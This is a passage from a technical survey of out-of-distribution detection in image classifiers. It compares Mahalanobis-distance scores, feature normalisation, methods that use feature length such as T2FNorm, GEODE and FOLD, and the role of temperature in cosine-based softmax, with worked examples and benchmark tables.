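3. For a test feature z, compute the squared distance to each class, d_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).
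4. Take the smallest of these distances, with a minus sign, as the detection score.

Suppose a class has its mean at (6,1), and its features have a variance of 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. The points (8,1) and (6,3) are both 2 away from the mean. The inverse covariance matrix divides each squared difference by the variance along that axis, so (8,1) gets a squared distance of 4/4 = 1 and (6,3) gets 4/0.25 = 16. The second point is farther by this measure because a shift of 2 is one standard deviation along the first axis but four along the second.

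The method assumes that the features of each class follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, and that all classes have the same covariance matrix. Estimating a separate matrix for each class would need far more data than is usually available. A covariance matrix for features with 1,024 coordinates has 524,800 distinct entries, but ImageNet has only about 1,200 training images per class.

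### Why short features pass as familiar

The Mahalanobis distance works very well on some networks and poorly on others that classify just as accurately. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, begin with two vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. Both came already trained, first on ImageNet-21k and then on the smaller ImageNet-1K. SwinV2-B has an accuracy of 87.1%, but its FPR95 on NINCO, a near-OOD set, was 58.2%. ViT-B/16, trained with a recipe called augreg, has an accuracy of 84.5% and an FPR95 of 31.3%.

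They trace the difference to feature length. If the features of a class are Gaussian, the squared length has an average of

E‖z‖² = tr(Σ) + ‖μ‖²,

where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of all coordinates. When the variation is spread over many directions, the actual squared lengths stay close to this average, because high values in some coordinates offset low values in others. With a mean of zero and independent coordinates of variance 1, the length varies by about 52% of its average in two dimensions and by about 2% in 1,024.

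Müller and Hein checked this for SwinV2-B, which has 1,024 feature coordinates. They drew artificial features from Gaussians with the class means and covariance matrix estimated from the network, and their lengths varied little. But the lengths of the real training features varied widely, both within and between classes, and had a long-tailed distribution.

The assumption of a shared covariance also fitted poorly. The squared relative difference between each class's variance and the shared variance, averaged over all directions and classes, was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for the augreg model. A typical class variance therefore differed from the shared variance by about 51% in SwinV2-B and about 22% in the augreg model.

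Feature length then distorts the score. In SwinV2-B, long features received large distances and short features small ones, whether or not the images were familiar. A feature near the origin can count as close to a class even though the class mean is somewhere else, because in high dimensions the members of a class lie far from their own mean.

For example, take a class with a mean of length 20 and 1,024 independent coordinates, each with variance 1. On average, members lie at a squared distance of 1,024 from the mean, and a threshold of about 1,100 accepts 95% of them. Their average squared length is 1,024 + 400 = 1,424. Now take an unfamiliar feature of this length at a right angle to the class mean, and change only its length:

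| Length, relative to a typical member | Squared distance to the class mean | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,096 | Flag |
| 1 | 1,824 | Flag |
| 0.5 | 756 | Accept |
| 0 | 400 | Accept |

The feature points in the wrong direction in every row, but the detector accepts it once it is short enough. The detector ranks the origin as more typical than nearly all real members of the class.

Müller and Hein did the same with real features. They multiplied the SwinV2-B features of the NINCO images by a constant and left the ImageNet features alone. The detector flagged every NINCO image at twice the original length and accepted all of them at every length from half the original down to zero. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because only the length changed.

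### Mahalanobis++

Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, is to normalise every training feature, estimate the class means and the covariance matrix from the normalised features, and normalise each test feature before computing the distance. In SwinV2-B, normalisation reduced the mismatch between class variances and the shared variance from 0.26 to 0.12 and brought the features closer to a Gaussian distribution. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the rejected 5% came from 728 of the 1,000 classes instead of 634, so the errors were less concentrated in particular classes.

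On NINCO, the FPR95 of SwinV2-B fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. Müller and Hein then tested 44 ImageNet models on the five OOD sets of OpenOOD. These are the average FPR95 values over all models, in per cent:

| Score | All five sets | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 52.7 | 65.6 | 44.0 |
| kNN | 48.9 | 69.5 | 35.1 |
| ViM | 41.9 | 62.7 | 28.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5 | 62.5 | 29.1 |
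| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8 | 58.8 | 30.5 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9 | 52.9 | 23.0 |

ViM combines the logits with the length of the feature's component outside the main directions of the training data. Relative Mahalanobis, an earlier attempt to improve near-OOD detection, subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together. It also benefits from normalisation, which lowers its overall average to 38.9%.

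Normalisation improved the ordinary Mahalanobis score on 41 of the 44 models, by an average of 7.6 points over all 44. This average slightly overstates the benefit for models trained without normalisation, because the largest improvement, from 95.5% to 44.5%, came from a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss that already normalises features. Without that model, the average gain is about 6.6 points. On NINCO, whose creators removed images of ImageNet classes, the average gain over all 44 models was larger, at 10.9 points.

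The same change helped with blank and noisy images, which should be easy to detect. Müller and Hein tested 17 sets of synthetic images, such as black or single-colour pictures, and counted a set as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of its images. SwinV2-B failed on 10 of the 17 sets with the ordinary Mahalanobis distance and on none with Mahalanobis++. Images with little variation tend to produce short features, which the detector accepts when it uses the ordinary distance. In many models, however, photographs of unfamiliar objects had longer features than ImageNet photographs. *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park et al., 2023) had reported the opposite, mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time.

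Other models still failed many of the noise tests after normalisation. Across the 39 models for which Müller and Hein list results, normalisation reduced the average number of failures from 9.1 to 3.3, but 20 models still failed at least one test. ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, still failed 15 tests when trained only on ImageNet-1K, but none when pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Short features therefore cannot be the only reason why models mistake synthetic images for familiar ones.

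### Where normalisation made detection worse

The three exceptions were two augreg vision transformers and a ResNet-50. FPR95 rose from 25.7% to 28.3% on the base-size transformer, from 21.0% to 23.9% on the large one, and from 49.5% to 52.0% on the ResNet-50.

The augreg features already met the assumptions well. Their lengths varied little and did not correlate with the Mahalanobis score, so there was little for normalisation to correct. The augreg2 model has the same architecture and pretraining as the base-size augreg model, but the final stage of its training used a different learning rate and different image augmentations. Its feature lengths varied a lot, and normalisation reduced its FPR95 from 54.2% to 38.2%. The final stage of training can therefore determine whether normalisation helps, even when accuracy hardly changes. Müller and Hein leave open why the augreg recipe produces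 such regular features. Their explanation accounts for why normalisation did not help augreg, but the loss of almost three points suggests that the remaining differences in length carried some useful information.

On the ResNet-50, the average combines two opposite effects. Normalisation reduced near-OOD FPR95 from 75.5% to 65.4% but raised far-OOD FPR95 from 32.2% to 43.0%. ResNet-101 showed the same pattern, and its near-OOD gain was large enough to improve its average.

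Kim and Yoon (2026) re-ran the test in *MahaVar* and got a very different result for ResNet-50, with normalisation reducing average FPR95 from 83.86% to 45.11%. The two groups' networks probably had different weights, since even the AUROC of the softmax score differed, at 77.5% for Müller and Hein and 81.61% for Kim and Yoon. For Swin-B, a relative of SwinV2-B, FPR95 fell from 56.31% to 48.26%. For ViT-B it rose slightly, from 48.42% to 48.90%, while AUROC improved from 87.10% to 87.90%.

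Whether normalisation helps therefore depends on the particular trained network, and its architecture alone is a poor guide. A practical check that needs no out-of-distribution images is to compare the spread of the training feature lengths with the spread expected under the fitted Gaussians.

### Why kNN still trails

The kNN detector also works with normalised features, yet it was 14 points worse than Mahalanobis++ on average. Müller and Hein's results on NINCO help to separate the reasons. The table gives FPR95, in per cent:

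| Score | Average of 44 models | SwinV2-B |
|---|---|---|
| kNN, normalised features | 61.5 | 57.2 |
| Mahalanobis, raw features | 53.8 | 58.2 |
| Cosine to one reference vector per class | 53.1 | 45.9 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 42.9 | 31.3 |

The cosine score and kNN both ignore feature length, but the cosine score did better on all 44 models. It compares the input with one vector that summarises a class, whereas kNN relies on individual training images. Müller and Hein set k to 1,000. With about 1,200 images per class, the thousandth neighbour is likely to be near the far edge of the class or in a different class.

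Mahalanobis++ improves on the cosine by a further 10 points on average. It also uses the covariance matrix, which measures how much the features usually vary in each direction. Suppose two test features both lie 20° from a class mean, one in a direction in which members of the class often vary, perhaps because of lighting or pose, and the other in a direction in which they hardly vary. They have the same cosine, but the second has a much larger Mahalanobis distance. In principle kNN could capture the shape of the class from neighbouring examples, but a thousand or so examples cover very little of a 1,024-dimensional space.

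Knowing the variation helped little without normalisation. The Mahalanobis distance on raw features did no better on average than the plain cosine, and on SwinV2-B it was 12 points worse.

Kim and Yoon's results suggest that the covariance matters less. Averaged over three ImageNet networks, AUROC was 83.36% for kNN, 87.39% for Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean, and 87.75% for Mahalanobis++, so most of Mahalanobis++'s improvement over kNN came from using class means.

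However, their implementation may have weakened the effect of the covariance. To keep the matrix invertible, they added 0.001 to the variance of every coordinate. The variances of unit-length features sum to at most 1, so their average over the 2,048 coordinates of a ResNet-50 is at most 0.0005. The added constant is therefore at least twice the average variance. This reduces the relative differences in variance between directions and moves Mahalanobis++ closer to the Euclidean distance. Class means help in both studies, but how much the covariance adds probably depends on this constant.

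### Using the distances to the other classes

Mahalanobis++ uses only the distance to the nearest class. When Kim and Yoon sorted the distances to all classes from smallest to largest, familiar images typically had one small distance followed by a sharp rise to a plateau. For unfamiliar images, the smallest distance was larger and the rise was less sharp. Their score, MahaVar, adds the variance of the distances across classes:

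S(x) = −min d_c(x) + α · Var(d_c(x))

Here the distances come from normalised features, and α sets the weight of the variance. Suppose the distances from a familiar image to four classes are 4, 10, 10 and 10, and those from an unfamiliar image are 4, 6, 6 and 8. Mahalanobis++ gives both images a score of −4. The variances are 6.75 and 2, so with α = 0.1 MahaVar gives the familiar image −3.33 and the unfamiliar one −3.80.

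Kim and Yoon explain the difference in variance with the geometry of neural collapse. They assume that the features have been centred and then normalised, and that the C class means have length R, are equally spaced and add up to zero. For the ordinary squared distance,

‖z − μ_c‖² = 1 + R² − 2 z·μ_c,

so only the dot products differ between classes. Their average is zero because the means add up to zero. Working out the variance for equally spaced means gives

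Var = 4R²ρ / (C − 1),

where ρ is the squared length of the part of z that lies in the subspace spanned by the class means. It is 1 if the feature lies entirely within that subspace and 0 if the feature is at a right angle to all the class means. If familiar features lie entirely inside the subspace, no unfamiliar feature can have a higher variance. Kim and Yoon describe this as an idealised limit. In their tests, the average ρ was higher for familiar images in all 22 combinations of network and OOD set in which the features had at least as many coordinates as there were classes.

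The formula also shows that the variance can miss features that lie between classes. Take three class means of length one, 120° apart in a plane. A feature at one of the means has squared distances of 0, 3 and 3. A feature of length one midway between two of them has 1, 1 and 4. Both sets have a variance of 2, although only the first has a single clear minimum. In this geometry, the variance detects features that leave the plane but not those between the classes within it, so the distance to the nearest class is needed to detect the latter. This fits the poor result for variance alone on ImageNet, an AUROC of 59.91%.

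Averaged over ResNet-50, Swin-B and ViT-B, the results on ImageNet were as follows, in per cent:

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 80.24 | 62.86 |
| Mahalanobis with the variance term | 86.76 | 52.33 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 87.75 | 47.42 |
| MahaVar | 88.64 | 44.74 |

Normalisation accounts for most of the improvement over the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. Adding the variance to Mahalanobis++ raised AUROC by about 1.2 points on ResNet-50 and Swin-B but by only 0.3 on ViT-B. ViT-B's features have 768 coordinates, but 1,000 equally spaced class means need at least 999.

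On ResNet-50, MahaVar had a lower AUROC (88.24%) than SCALE (90.42%), which multiplies each feature vector by a factor computed from that vector's largest values. But on Swin-B, SCALE's AUROC was 63.57%, compared with 89.49% for MahaVar.

Unlike Mahalanobis++, MahaVar also needs examples of unfamiliar data to set α. Kim and Yoon chose α with validation images from OpenImage-O for ImageNet and from Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR, and their tests included other images from the same two sources. The best values ranged from 0.015 for CIFAR-10 to 0.1 for Swin-B. Setting α too high can make detection worse than leaving out the variance term. On the ResNet-50 validation data, AUROC was 92.25% without the term, 92.75% at α = 0.05 and 89.30% at α = 0.2.

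A value that works for one kind of unfamiliar data can fail on another. On CIFAR-10, the variance term raised the average AUROC from 90.80% to 91.12%, still below kNN's 91.81%. But when the unfamiliar data was SVHN's house numbers, the term lowered AUROC from 90.24% to 85.18% and raised FPR95 from 60.15% to 83.94%.

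## If length misleads, why do some detectors rely on it?

Mahalanobis++ improves on the ordinary Mahalanobis distance by ignoring the feature norm. Other detectors use the feature norm as the detection score and flag an image when its feature is short.

Both approaches can work on the same network. In SwinV2-B, Müller and Hein's main example, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance wrongly accepts short features that a threshold on length would flag. Length can therefore be informative and still mislead a detector whose formula treats it the wrong way. How informative it is depends largely on the network's training.

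### Why unfamiliar images might have short features

In many image classifiers, each coordinate of the feature measures how strongly some pattern appears in the image. *T2FNorm* (Regmi, Panthi and colleagues, 2023) suggests that unfamiliar images lack the patterns of the known classes, so they activate the coordinates less and their features are shorter.

Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give a more formal explanation. They measure length by the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, and compare it with the logits of a simplified classifier in which every positive weight becomes +1 and every other weight becomes −1. The new logit for a class is the sum of the coordinates with weight +1, minus the sum of the rest. This logit cannot exceed the L1 norm. Since ReLU features have no negative coordinates,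 it equals the L1 norm if every nonzero coordinate has weight +1.

Park and colleagues argue that training brings the correct class close to this case. The L1 norm of a familiar image's features then measures confidence, and unfamiliar images have short features for the same reason that they usually have low top logits.

The last step does not always hold, because the simplified classifier can assign low confidence to a long feature. Suppose the simplified weights of three classes are (+1,−1,−1), (−1,+1,−1) and (−1,−1,+1). A familiar feature (6,1,0) has an L1 norm of 7 and a top logit of 5. An unfamiliar feature (5,5,5) matches no class and has a top logit of −5, but its L1 norm is 15.

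Park and colleagues tested what kind of training makes length informative by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several sets of labels. Length separated unfamiliar images from the training images whenever the network had to tell training images apart, even if the labels were random, but not when all images had the same label. Length separated unfamiliar images from new CIFAR-10 images only if training images with the same label also had something in common.

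The L1 norm reached an AUROC of 92.40% on CIFAR-10 but only 57.99% on ImageNet. Dividing it by the number of nonzero coordinates gives the average size of the active coordinates, and this raised the AUROC to 94.90% and 92.32%. For example, (2,2,2,2) has a larger L1 norm than (6,1,0,0), but its average is 2 rather than 3.5. The correction helps because familiar images tended to activate fewer coordinates, which does not fit well with the simple explanation that unfamiliar images activate less of the network.

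### Normalising only during training

Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023), in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, make length more informative by normalising each feature before the final layer during training, so the loss depends only on the feature's direction. At test time, they remove the normalisation and use the raw length as the detection score.

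Haas and colleagues argue that a loss that ignores feature length frees length from neural collapse. With a cap on feature length, cross-entropy is lowest when all features have the same length and the features of each class share one direction. They suggest that an ordinary network meets this condition by producing features of similar length for any input, familiar or not. A loss that ignores length does not push the network to do this.

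Normalisation also tends to make features grow. Changing only a feature's length leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient is perpendicular to the feature. By Pythagoras, a perpendicular step of size 1 takes a feature of length 3 to length √10, or about 3.16. Many such steps produce long features unless weight decay counteracts them. On this account, length reflects how much training has adjusted the network to an image's patterns, so it would measure familiarity.

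This account is only approximate, because training changes weights that all images share, and a feature may not move exactly along its own gradient. Haas and colleagues leave the exact mechanism to future work. They found that features that ended up longer had changed more from epoch to epoch, but they measured change by squared distance, which tends to be larger for long vectors anyway.

Their measurements of length are more direct evidence. In an ordinary ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 photographs, house numbers, random noise and photographs with shuffled pixels all had features of roughly the same average length. After training with normalisation, the CIFAR-10 features were much longer than the others. These are the AUROC values with length as the score and CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, in per cent:

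| Network | Training | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Ordinary | 82.4 | 84.4 | 86.4 |
| VGG16 | Normalised | 95.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 77.8 | 81.0 | 80.5 |
| ResNet-18 | Normalised | 97.4 | 88.7 | 91.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 85.8 | 77.7 | 77.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Normalised | 98.6 | 90.4 | 91.9 |

The ordinary networks trained for 350 epochs, and the normalised ones for only 60 or 100. ResNet-18 lost about one point of classification accuracy, and ResNet-50 lost none. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, ResNet-50 improved from 83.0% to 91.1% on SVHN but only from 73.2% to 77.1% on CIFAR-10 images.

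The baseline in this comparison is weak because length is a poor score for an ordinary network. The normalised ResNet-18 averages 89.9% on the two near-OOD sets, while kNN reached 90.64% on the same sets in OpenOOD with an ordinarily trained ResNet-18. The training details differ, but the new recipe has no clear advantage on near-OOD data.

The results also cast doubt on neural collapse as the explanation. Longer training increases collapse, which should make the lengths in an ordinary network less informative. Yet the ordinary ResNet-18's AUROC on SVHN rose from 65.6% at 60 epochs to 77.8% at 350.

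### T2FNorm

Regmi and colleagues proposed nearly the same training at about the same time. During training, their method, T2FNorm, normalises the feature and divides it by τ = 0.1, which gives it a length of 10 before the final layer. The final layer's weight vectors are not normalised. For detection, T2FNorm skips the normalisation but still divides the feature by τ, so any score based on logits also reflects the feature's length.

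With ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, the average feature lengths were:

| Training | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.16 | 5.43 | 1.13 |
| LogitNorm | 1.90 | 0.69 | 2.83 |
| T2FNorm | 0.90 | 0.15 | 6.01 |

Regmi and colleagues interpret the length of 0.90 as a sign that familiar features settle near the unit hypersphere while unfamiliar ones stay well inside it. But, as with LogitNorm, the loss cannot pull features towards any particular length. Haas and colleagues also normalised features in training, and some of their CIFAR-10 features were longer than 40. The absolute length probably depends on weight decay and other training settings, but detection depends on the ratio between familiar and unfamiliar feature lengths.

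Averaged over three architectures, the FPR95 values were as follows, in per cent:

| Familiar data | Score | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | T2FNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax | 51.9 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy | 34.5 | 55.3 | 20.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax | 79.4 | 67.6 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 75.0 | 68.5 | 63.0 |

T2FNorm is only slightly better than LogitNorm with the softmax score, but it also works well with the energy score. Most of the test sets are far-OOD and include the cropped and resized LSUN images, whose artefacts make detection easier.

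Removing the normalisation before scoring is essential. When Regmi and colleagues kept it, the softmax FPR95 of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 rose from 19.7% to 48.66%, close to the 53.4% from ordinary training. Most of the softmax score's improvement over ordinary training therefore came from feature length. A score designed for directions, such as kNN, might lose less if the normalisation were kept.

### Combining length with distance

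A detector can also use both kinds of information separately. Noh, Jeong and Lee (2023), in *Simple and Effective Out-of-Distribution Detection via Cosine-based Softmax Loss*, train the network to classify by cosines, which removes the lengths of both features and weight vectors from the loss. Their detection score is

S(x) = ‖z‖ / M(x),

where M(x) is the product of the Mahalanobis distances at several layers. For the last layer, they compute the distance from normalised features. With this layer alone, (6,1) and (0.6,0.1) have the same distance, but the first gets a score ten times as high. Long features in a familiar direction score highest.

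Noh and colleagues argue that feature length is proportional to the probability that an input is familiar. To derive this, they write both the cosine and the class probability as fractions and match the denominators. This does not prove the claim, since equal fractions can have different denominators. Their experiment supports it better. When they blended CIFAR-10 photographs with SVHN house numbers, the average feature became shorter as the share of SVHN increased.

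With a 100-layer DenseNet, the combined score reached an average AUROC of 99.6% on CIFAR-10 and 98.3% on CIFAR-100. These figures are probably too high, because four of the six OOD sets were cropped or resized copies of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN. On ImageNet-30, a set of 30 ImageNet classes, the method averaged 92.5% over eight OOD sets, compared with 93.6% for CSI, a more complicated method based on contrastive training. For this test, Noh and colleagues used only the last layer's distance, because the distances at earlier layers could barely separate familiar images from rotated copies.

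Retraining the whole network may be unnecessary. Noh and colleagues took ordinary DenseNets and trained only the last block and the classifier with the cosine loss for 20 epochs. On CIFAR-10, AUROC was above 99.4% on all six OOD sets, and accuracy fell from 95.1% to 94.1%.

Park and colleagues also found that length and distance complement each other. On ImageNet, kNN had an AUROC of 90.27% and their corrected norm had 92.32%. Dividing the kNN distance by the corrected norm gave 92.99%.

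### Why short features are not a general rule

These recipes depend on training that makes length informative. In many of the pretrained models that Müller and Hein tested, as in Zhang and Xiang's focal-loss network, unfamiliar photographs had longer features than familiar ones, so a detector that flags short features would do worse than guessing. Even vision transformers with the same architecture can differ. Müller and Hein found long-tailed length distributions in several of them, with the tail towards short lengths in some and long lengths in others.

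It also matters where a detector measures length from. In an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Abrahao reports average lengths from the origin of 6.25 for familiar features and 5.93 for unfamiliar ones, a difference of 5%. When length was measured from the mean of all familiar features, near-OOD features were 16% shorter than familiar ones and far-OOD features were 24% shorter. ReLU features share a large component, which can hide differences in the rest when length is measured from the origin.

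The norm may also work better when measured at a layer other than the last. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) measures the norm after each block of the network, for both familiar images and artificial OOD images made from them. It selects the block with the largest ratio of familiar to artificial norms. According to Haas and colleagues, the artificial images have shuffled pixels, and the method works on far-OOD data but not on near-OOD data.

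### GEODE: setting length by angle

GEODE, the training method that Abrahao proposed in 2026, directly teaches the network to shorten unfamiliar features. It needs no real OOD images:

1. Shuffle each coordinate separately among the features in a batch, so that each artificial feature combines coordinates from many images.
2. Find s, the highest cosine between the artificial feature and any class mean.
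3. Set the target length to t = s²·α·r, where r is the average length of familiar features and α is usually 0.2.
4. Add to the loss the squared difference between the artificial feature's length and t.

With r = 6, the target is 0.97 for a feature with a cosine of 0.9 and 0.012 for one with a cosine of 0.1. Abrahao wanted to avoid pulling every artificial feature to the origin because that would distort the distances near the known classes, which kNN relies on. On CIFAR-10, setting the target to zero for all artificial features raised the softmax score's AUROC by 3.8 points but lowered kNN's by 0.3.

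The angle probably matters for only a minority of the artificial features. In an ordinary network, their highest cosine with a class mean averaged 0.096. At that cosine, GEODE's target is less than 0.2% of the normal length, so for a typical artificial feature its target is close to zero too.

*BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method from the same group, places the artificial features closer to the classes by mixing two familiar features from different classes. Such mixtures are often short to begin with; the average of (1,0) and (0,1), for example, has a length of 0.71. During training, an extra part of the network learns to assign these mixtures to smaller distances from the overall mean. Detection then uses standard scores without that part.

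GEODE's near-OOD AUROC values, in per cent, were:

| Familiar data | Training | Softmax | Energy | kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 88.03 | 87.58 | 90.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | GEODE | 90.30 | 92.30 | 89.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 81.69 | 82.03 | 81.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | GEODE | 81.85 | 82.25 | 81.37 |
| ImageNet-200 | Ordinary | 83.34 | 82.50 | 80.40 |
| ImageNet-200 | GEODE | 82.28 | 81.56 | 80.59 |

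The gains are clear only on CIFAR-10, where GEODE also penalises familiar features that are shorter than average. Without this penalty, the gains fell to 1.4 points for softmax and 2.3 for energy, but kNN improved by 0.5 points instead of losing 1.6. On CIFAR-100, where both networks trained for 400 epochs, the differences are too small to matter. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, GEODE lowered two of the three scores despite training for more than twice as long.

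GEODE did not help a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 either. Abrahao attributes this partly to LayerNorm, which rescales each feature's coordinates to a fixed variance before the classifier and so removes most differences in length. LayerNorm then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, which can restore some of those differences. This may be why Müller and Hein still found widely varying lengths in some transformers.

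### FOLD: partial normalisation

Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, keep part of the length in a detector for already trained networks. Their method, FOLD, divides each feature by a power of its length:

z′ = z / ‖z‖^α

With α = 0 the feature is unchanged, and with α = 1 its length becomes one. With α = 0.5, features of length 4 and 16 shrink to lengths 2 and 4, so a fourfold difference becomes twofold.

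FOLD then measures how sharply the energy score curves around z′. For a linear final layer, this curvature works out as

Σ pₖ‖wₖ‖² − ‖Σ pₖwₖ‖², summed over the classes k,

where pₖ is the softmax probability of class k. It is close to zero when one class has almost all the probability, and larger when the probability is spread over classes with different weight vectors. A high value marks an input as unfamiliar. For two classes with weight vectors (1,0) and (0,1), the values are:

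| Feature | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6,1) | 0.013 | 0.206 | 0.424 |
| (60,50) | 0.0001 | 0.369 | 0.498 |

Like the softmax probability, the curvature without normalisation wrongly ranks (60,50) as more familiar than (6,1). Both partial and full normalisation correct the order.

On real images, the best amount of normalisation depended on the dataset. These are FOLD's average AUROC values over near-OOD and far-OOD sets, in per cent:

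| Familiar data | No normalisation | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.72 | 92.42 | 92.46 |
| ImageNet-200 | 87.81 | 88.65 | 62.23 |

The collapse on ImageNet-200 probably has more than one cause. Park, Jung and colleagues attribute it to the loss of useful information in the feature norm. Full normalisation lowered the energy score from 87.51% to 64.92%, but it slightly raised the softmax score, from 87.41% to 87.65%, which should also have fallen if length were essential.

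Scale may cause much of the collapse. Reducing every feature to length one also shrinks all the logits, so the probabilities of 200 classes become nearly equal. The highest probability can still rank images by small differences, but energy then depends mainly on the average logit, and the curvature hardly varies. Multiplying the normalised features by a constant would make the logits larger without restoring differences in length, which would show whether the collapse comes from the smaller scale or from losing those differences.

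AutoFOLD, a version of FOLD, chooses α without OOD images. It removes the correct class's logit from the outputs for familiar validation images, then selects the α that best separates the altered outputs from the originals. Its AUROC, averaged over four benchmarks, was 86.24%, level with kNN (86.23%) and below FOLD with a fixed α for each dataset (87.20%). Because removing a logit does not change the feature's length, AutoFOLD cannot test whether unfamiliar images have shorter features.

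### When to keep the length

The choice depends on the training and on the score:

| Training | Score | What to do with length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Mahalanobis, cosine or kNN | Normalise by default |
| Ordinary | Softmax, energy or curvature | Keep it, or reduce it partly if validation supports this |
| Ordinary | Length alone | Avoid this score unless tests on the network support it |
| Features normalised in the loss | Length, softmax or energy | Remove the normalisation before scoring |
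| Features normalised in the loss | Mahalanobis | Normalise for the distance, then use length as a separate factor |

One way to test whether length is informative in a particular network is to check whether the network classifies held-out familiar images more accurately when their features are longer. In the ResNet-18 that Haas and colleagues trained with normalisation, accuracy rose almost steadily with length, while in the ordinary network the trend was noisy. If there is no such trend, length is unlikely to be a good measure of familiarity.

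A second check is to shuffle the pixels of the held-out images and measure the length of their features again. If the shuffled images do not have clearly shorter features than the originals, a detector should not treat short features as a sign of unfamiliarity. Passing this test is weak evidence about near-OOD data, because shuffled images look nothing like the known classes. A harder test is to leave a few classes out of training and use them as unfamiliar data, but this requires training another network.

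## What does the temperature do when scores are cosines?

Classifying by cosines removes feature length from the logits, and with it the scale that softmax needs. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the logits of two classes can differ by at most 2. Suppose ten prototypes are equally spaced, so that every pair has a cosine of −1/9, and a feature points exactly along the prototype of its class. No feature could fit this arrangement better, but softmax gives its class a probability of only

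e¹ / (e¹ + 9e^(−1/9)) = 0.252.

Dividing the cosines by a temperature τ below 1 restores the scale. At τ = 0.1 the same feature gets a probability of 0.9999. With more classes the temperature has to be lower, because more wrong classes share the remaining probability. These are the probabilities for a perfect feature and equally spaced prototypes:

| Classes | τ = 1 | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
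| 10 | 0.252 | 0.966 | 0.9999 |
| 100 | 0.027 | 0.612 | 0.996 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.130 | 0.957 |

A detector can use one temperature in training and another in its detection score, and the best values for the two can be far apart.

### The lowest possible loss

A high training temperature puts a floor under the loss. With k classes, the correct class's cosine is at most 1 and each of the others is at least −1, so the probability of the correct class is at most

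e^(1/τ) / (e^(1/τ) + (k−1)e^(−1/τ)) = 1 / (1 + (k−1)e^(−2/τ)).

The cross-entropy loss therefore cannot fall below log(1 + (k−1)e^(−2/τ)). For ten classes and τ = 1, the bound is 0.7966. Wei and colleagues proved the same bound for LogitNorm, whose normalised logits also lie between −1/τ and 1/τ, and used it to explain why LogitNorm needs a small τ. With τ = 0.04, their setting for CIFAR-10, the bound is practically zero.

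The true minimum is higher than the bound. The loss reaches the bound only if all nine wrong prototypes point directly away from the feature, but then those prototypes coincide and the network cannot distinguish their classes. With equally spaced prototypes and τ = 1, the loss of a perfect feature is 1.377. In LogitNorm the logit vector has a fixed length, so if one entry is 1/τ, all the others must be zero. Its lowest loss for ten classes at τ = 1 is 1.420. Guessing gives a loss of log 10, or 2.303, so at τ = 1 going from guessing to perfection lowers the loss by less than one unit.

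A very low temperature has the opposite drawback. Suppose a feature has a cosine of 0.6 with its own prototype and 0.5 with the only other prototype. At τ = 0.1, its class gets a probability of 0.731, and the loss is still large enough for training to move the feature closer to its prototype. At τ = 0.01, the probability is already 0.99995, so the loss is close to zero and training leaves the feature about where it is, 53° from its prototype. That is good enough for classification but bad for a detector that relies on familiar features being near a prototype.

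### Learning the scale

Techapanurak and colleagues measured how much the training temperature matters for detection. They trained a Wide ResNet with several fixed scales, where the scale s is 1/τ, and used the largest cosine as the detection score. The unfamiliar images came from the resized copy of Tiny ImageNet, whose artefacts make detection easier. AUROC, in per cent, was:

| Scale s | τ | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
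|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.063 | 94.09 | 82.76 |
| 32 | 0.031 | 96.53 | 89.02 |
| 64 | 0.016 | 87.06 | 95.66 |
| 128 | 0.008 | 62.02 | 94.82 |
| Learned | Varies | 95.16 | 91.30 |
| Learned, no weight decay on the final layer | Varies | 97.66 | 95.84 |

The best fixed temperature was lower for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, as expected with more classes. On CIFAR-10, a scale of 128 lowered AUROC to 62.02%, compared with 89.22% for an ordinary network with the softmax score. This is consistent with the argument that very low temperatures leave features too far from their prototypes, although the experiment did not measure those distances.

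To avoid tuning the scale for each dataset, Techapanurak and colleagues let the network compute it from each image's feature z:

s = exp(BN(w_s·z + b_s)).

The model learns the vector w_s and the number b_s along with its other weights. BN is batch normalisation, which standardises a number across the images in a batch and then applies a learned factor and shift. The exponential keeps the scale positive. Because z still has its original length here, its length can affect the predicted probabilities through s, but not the detection score, which uses the largest cosine without s.

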